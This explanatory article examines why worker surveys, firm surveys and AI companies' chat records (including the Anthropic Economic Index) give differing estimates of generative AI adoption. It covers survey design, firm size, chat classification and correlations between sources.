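Differences between industries don't explain much of the gap either. If the gap arose because workers were concentrated in industries that use a lot of AI and firms in industries that use less, worker and firm rates would be similar within each industry. Allen's figures for late 2025 show large gaps in every industry.

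| Industry | Workers using generative AI, RPS (%) | Firms using AI, BTOS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 70 | 37 |
| Finance | 63 | 30 |
| Professional services | 62 | 33 |
| Real estate and rental | 58 | 24 |
| Wholesale trade | 48 | 13 |
| Accommodation and food | 21 | 8 |

Part of each gap comes from firm size, because these BTOS rates count every firm equally, whatever its size. The BTOS also leaves out government employers and self-employed people without staff, while the RPS includes both.

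A more promising explanation is what respondents count as use. The second supplement asked separately whether employees had used AI to help with work tasks, and the questionnaire in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) gives writing emails and summarizing documents as examples. The share of firms answering yes was 23%, and these firms employed 41% of workers. When asked about AI use by the business, 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, said yes.

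John Haltiwanger, a University of Maryland economist who worked on the supplement, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that he had expected this difference to be bigger. He thinks some managers know their staff use AI for things like email but don't require it, and so don't regard it as something the firm does. The RPS would count those employees as users.

The BTOS figure of 41% is the same as the RPS rate for November 2025, but this is partly a coincidence. The BTOS figure includes everyone who works at a firm where some employees use AI, and many of them won't use it themselves. If three quarters of them used it, the figure would fall to 31%, ten points below the RPS rate.

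Employees may also be using AI without telling anyone. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found that a fair amount of workplace use happened without management's knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that this is still a major reason for the gap, because executives in the SBU report high adoption. But the person who fills in a Census form may know less than a senior executive, and the gap is widest where it is hardest to know what colleagues are doing.

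Bick and colleagues found that 26% of American workers in workplaces with fewer than ten people used AI, compared with 53% in workplaces with more than 250. In the winter of 2025–26, the BTOS rate was around 18% for small firms and 30% for the largest. The gap between the two surveys was therefore roughly eight points for small employers and 23 for the largest. The comparison is rough, because a workplace may be one branch of a much larger firm and the worker figures pool surveys from 2025 and 2026. Still, a manager answering for 3,000 people can't see what they all use as easily as the owner of a six-person business can, which would help explain why the gap is wider at large firms.

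"Do not know" answers also lower the adoption rates reported by firm surveys. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents gave that answer about AI. The published rates count them in the total, in effect as non-users. Leaving them out would raise the firm-weighted rate only from 18% to about 20%. The employment-weighted rate could rise much more if big firms are less certain, and there is some evidence that they are. When the Bureau asked AI-using firms in 2023–24 whether AI had taken over tasks from workers, 8% answered "don't know", but Bonney and colleagues found that those firms accounted for 37% of employment. The 37% is imprecise and comes from a different question. But if firms with a quarter of all employees had answered "do not know" to the main question in late 2025, leaving them out would have raised the employment-weighted rate from 32% to about 43%.

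In Gallup's polling, 47% of employees reported that their organization had adopted AI. Of the two firm surveys, the BTOS rate for the winter of 2025–26 was lower, and the SBU rate was much higher, at 78%.

### Why executives report so much more

Allen suggests that people who answer for their firms, especially senior leaders, may now face pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure. A few years ago, they may have faced pressure not to report it because companies were worried about security. Nobody has measured either effect. If executives do overstate adoption, the SBU figure would be too high, but that wouldn't explain why the BTOS figure is low.

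Another explanation, from Haltiwanger, is that the BTOS and the Atlanta Fed survey cover different mixes of firm sizes and industries. Among larger firms in the industries that use AI most, he and his colleagues found BTOS adoption rates of 50% to 70%. He says this matches the Atlanta Fed's results once the mix of firms is similar. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey of executives that would also fit this explanation, in which more than half of nearly 750 firms had invested in AI.

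Firm size can't explain much of the gap between the SBU and the BTOS. The SBU over-samples large firms, with 27% of its respondents at firms with 250 or more employees, but 38% are at firms with fewer than 50. Applying the BTOS rates from October 2026 to the SBU's mix of firm sizes gives about 31%, while the SBU's unweighted rate was 69% almost a year earlier. Industry would have to account for nearly all of the remaining 38 points, but even in finance and professional services, only about a third of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025.

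Another possible explanation, according to Bick and colleagues, is that the SBU asks executives about their own use of AI before asking about the firm's. An executive who has just said yes may find it odd to then say no. The SBU is part of a larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Using that survey, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI, though they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. If executives count their own occasional use as the firm's, the survey could show very high adoption at firms where little else has changed.

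In Germany, the executive survey and the European survey of firms ask about similar lists of technologies, but the executive survey puts adoption at 65% and the European survey at 26%. The European survey goes to the people in charge of a firm's technology, who should know at least as much about the firm's AI as other executives do. Weighting probably explains only part of the gap, since removing the weights from the American data lowers the rate from 78% to 69%. The SBU's 78% is therefore a poor guide to how many Americans work at firms that use AI, and is more likely to be too high than too low.

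## What can the Anthropic Economic Index and other chat records say about adoption?

Surveys of workers and firms depend on what people remember, notice and choose to report. AI companies can examine the conversations themselves. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures from its records since February 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index, and researchers have done similar work with ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. These records show what people ask AI to do in far more detail than surveys do, but they don't show what share of people use it.

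### How Anthropic builds the Index

The Index matches conversations to O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 short task statements. For the first release, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used a million conversations from free and individual paid accounts in December 2024 and January 2025, leaving out business customers. A tool that runs on Claude assigned each conversation to the task it fitted best, and the researchers added up the tasks by occupation.

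Computer and mathematical occupations had the largest share of conversations, at 37.2%. Handa and colleagues found AI use in at least a quarter of the tasks of about 36% of occupations. A task counted once it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts, so the 36% figure doesn't show how many workers use AI. Five people who each asked Claude three times about exercises for a bad knee could be enough to mark a physical therapist's task as AI-assisted, even if none of them was a physical therapist. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people who want to eat better.

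By February 2026, computing tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's consumer service, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report, *Learning curves*. Personal conversations made up 42% and coursework 12%, which leaves less than half for work. For its latest report, in June 2026, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and began recording what each conversation produced, most often explanations (17%) and documents (15%).

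Anthropic also publishes the Anthropic AI Usage Index, which divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A state with 2% of that population and 3% of the use scores 1.5. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the five highest-scoring US states' share of population-adjusted use fell from 30% to 24%. The score is the closest measure in the Economic Index to an adoption rate, but a few heavy users can raise it as much as many light ones. It is also relative, so if use doubled everywhere, every state's score would stay the same.

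### From conversations to adoption

Chat records contain no non-users, so they can't produce an adoption rate on their own. Bick and colleagues set out what the records do measure in a short formula:

Chats for a task = the task's share of work × its adoption rate × chats per use

The adoption rate here is the share of workers doing a task who use generative AI for it. A task's chat share is the fraction of a platform's conversations classified as serving that task.

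| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work | 20% | 2% |
| Adoption rate | 30% | 60% |
| AI-assisted work, as a share of all work | 6% | 1.2% |
| Chats per use | 1 | 10 |
| Relative number of chats | 6 | 12 |

Task B produces twice as many chats as task A from a fifth of the assisted work. Its adoption rate is also twice as high, but the two ratios match by coincidence, because B needs ten times as many chats per use and is a tenth as common. If B needed only one chat per use, it would produce a fifth as many chats as A, and its adoption rate would still be 60%.

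The number of chats per use varies widely. Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its tool for longer automated jobs. The count also depends on how each company defines a chat. The ChatGPT researchers count each message, while the Claude and Copilot researchers count whole conversations.

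### Asking workers about their tasks

Since August 2025 the RPS has measured task-level adoption directly. Respondents give their occupation and see the ten O*NET activities rated most important for it, because a full list of thousands of tasks would be too long to go through. They tick the activities they do, and on average they tick 4.7. Those who use generative AI at work then tick the ones they regularly use it for.

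The task with the highest adoption rate is reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%), followed by preparing research reports (60.7%). Fewer than 3% of tasks have rates above 50%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different tasks.

Bick and colleagues compared these answers with three sets of chat records. Besides the Claude data, they used ChatGPT data based on the method of Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) in *How People Use ChatGPT*, and Copilot data from Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) in *Working with AI*. They sorted all the data into 332 task categories and calculated each category's share of AI use.

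| Source | Largest category | Its share of AI use (%) | Top ten categories' share (%) | Correlation with RPS | Rank correlation with RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | Directing organizational operations | 4.1 | 22.2 | – | – |
| Claude | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7 | 46.0 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT | Editing written materials | 15.1 | 53.0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Copilot | Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 23.2 | 60.8 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

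A correlation of 1 would mean that two sources' shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. All six pairwise correlations are below 0.4, including those between one company's records and another's. The lowest is 0.08, between Claude and Copilot.

The ordinary correlations depend heavily on a few very large categories. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the categories, run from 0.62 to 0.69 between the companies' records. The three companies' records therefore broadly agree on which tasks are common, while the survey differs from them. Either a flaw shared by the companies' methods or a flaw in the survey could explain the difference.

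### Does the classifier put chats in the wrong place?

Bick and colleagues think the main problem is that the companies' classifiers have no information about the user's occupation. Many O*NET tasks combine an activity with its purpose in a particular occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analyzing data for a paper, O*NET would count this as researching a topic in their area of expertise. A classifier given only the conversation may well choose "Analyze data to identify trends", which isn't on O*NET's task list for economics professors.

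Their clearest example is editing, which accounts for more than 15% of ChatGPT chats, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it as a task. Far more people than that edit, but in most occupations O*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. A classifier working only from the text of a chat can therefore group many different kinds of work under "editing".

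Anthropic's survey of Claude users, launched in April 2026, also suggests that adding up tasks by occupation is a poor way to find out which occupations use AI. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that managers use Claude for things other than managing, though the survey isn't representative.

The RPS has the opposite problem with editing, which makes up 0.1% of the AI uses its respondents report. A nurse or sales manager who has ChatGPT edit a report won't see "editing" on the survey's list unless it is among the ten most important activities for their occupation. In earlier waves, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked about basic activities instead, and writing was the most common use, as in the ChatGPT records. The differences between the survey and the chat records seem to come more from how uses are labeled than from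 what people do.

Broader categories remove some of the disagreement. With 37 categories instead of 332, the correlation with the RPS rises to 0.54 for both ChatGPT and Claude, but only to 0.21 for Copilot.

Misclassification probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the RPS shares ignore how often people use AI for each task. A programmer who uses Claude thirty times a day to design software and a manager who asks about a budget every other week each count once for their task. If the most popular tasks took many chats each, chats would be more concentrated than the survey shares even with perfect classification.

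Bick and colleagues point out that a handful of categories account for nearly all of the chat records' excess over the RPS, while the shortfalls are spread over many. No category has more than 4.1% of use in the RPS, so none can fall short by more than 4.1 points, but a category can exceed its RPS share by 20 points or more. Bick and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that generic categories absorb chats that belong in many others, but much of it would appear whatever made the chat records so concentrated, including heavy use by programmers.

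### Who is using Claude?

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 6% of US adults used Claude, or about one in eight of those who used any chatbot. Anthropic's *Economic Research* page puts the US share of Claude use at 21.6%, so the comparison is between American workers and Claude users worldwide, many of whom aren't working when they use it.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that this selection matters more than researchers usually allow. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of those through the company's interface for developers and businesses, compared with 3.4% of US employment. Yin and Ogut estimated a negative relationship between AI exposure and employment using the consumer data, and a positive but statistically insignificant one using the business data. The same classifier labeled both sets of conversations, so they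 attribute the difference to who the users are.

This separates users from tasks less cleanly than it appears to, because Yin and Ogut infer users' occupations from the classified tasks. Managers who used the platform to write code would therefore look like programmers. Still, users do skew toward computer and mathematical occupations, which about 30% of the people in Anthropic's survey reported as their own.

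### How far to trust the comparison

Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher have a stake in the result because they offer their own adoption indexes as the alternative to chat-based ones. But Deming co-wrote the ChatGPT study, so he is criticizing his own work too.

Their measure relies on people remembering which tasks they regularly use AI for, and it leaves out uses outside the ten activities shown. The ten-task limit doesn't seem to distort the overall mix of work much, since task shares based on the shortened lists have a correlation of 0.88 with shares based on the full O*NET lists. But that correlation only checks what work people do, so the missing uses of AI could still be unusual.

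Small samples are another weakness. Bick and colleagues report a rate for any task with at least 20 responses, and some of those rates are zero, including the rate for maintaining medical equipment. If 10% of the people who do a task use AI for it, there is a 12% chance that none of 20 respondents will report using it.

The Claude data in the comparison are also old, coming from the release of March 27, 2025, while the survey answers run from August 2025 to May 2026. A footnote in the August 2026 version of the paper says that "no further updates have been released", which may refer only to Copilot. The release notes for Anthropic's dataset list updates in September 2025 and January 2026, and the March and June 2026 reports also came with new data.

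Claude use would probably look less concentrated in newer data. The ten most common tasks on the consumer service fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, partly because coding moved to other Anthropic products. Those percentages aren't comparable with the 46% in the table, because they are based on individual O*NET tasks, which are much narrower than the 332 categories.

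The weak match with the survey would probably remain with newer data. Yin and Ogut compared five Claude datasets, running up to February 2026, and found that the earliest and latest datasets ranked occupations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. No Claude or Copilot measure they tested had a correlation above 0.41 with the RPS figures for occupations. These results cover occupations, so the task-level comparison still needs to be repeated with current data.

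### Putting the two together

In the formula, a task's share of work and its adoption rate come from the RPS, and the number of chats comes from chat records. If both sources used the same task labels and covered the same users, dividing the number of chats by the RPS figures would give chats per use, a measure of intensity that the RPS task questions don't cover.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity also need both chat records and surveys. Chat records can show which tasks AI assists, and researchers can combine that with estimates of the gain on each task. But the share of all work that AI assists has to come from a survey that includes people who don't use it. If the average gain were 20%, output would rise by 2% if AI assisted 10% of all work, and by 6% if it assisted 30%.

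Researchers who study chat records could use survey data on people's jobs. Anthropic has already linked about 9,700 survey respondents to samples of their Claude sessions. Classifying those sessions twice, once with the user's occupation and once without it, would directly test Bick and colleagues' explanation.
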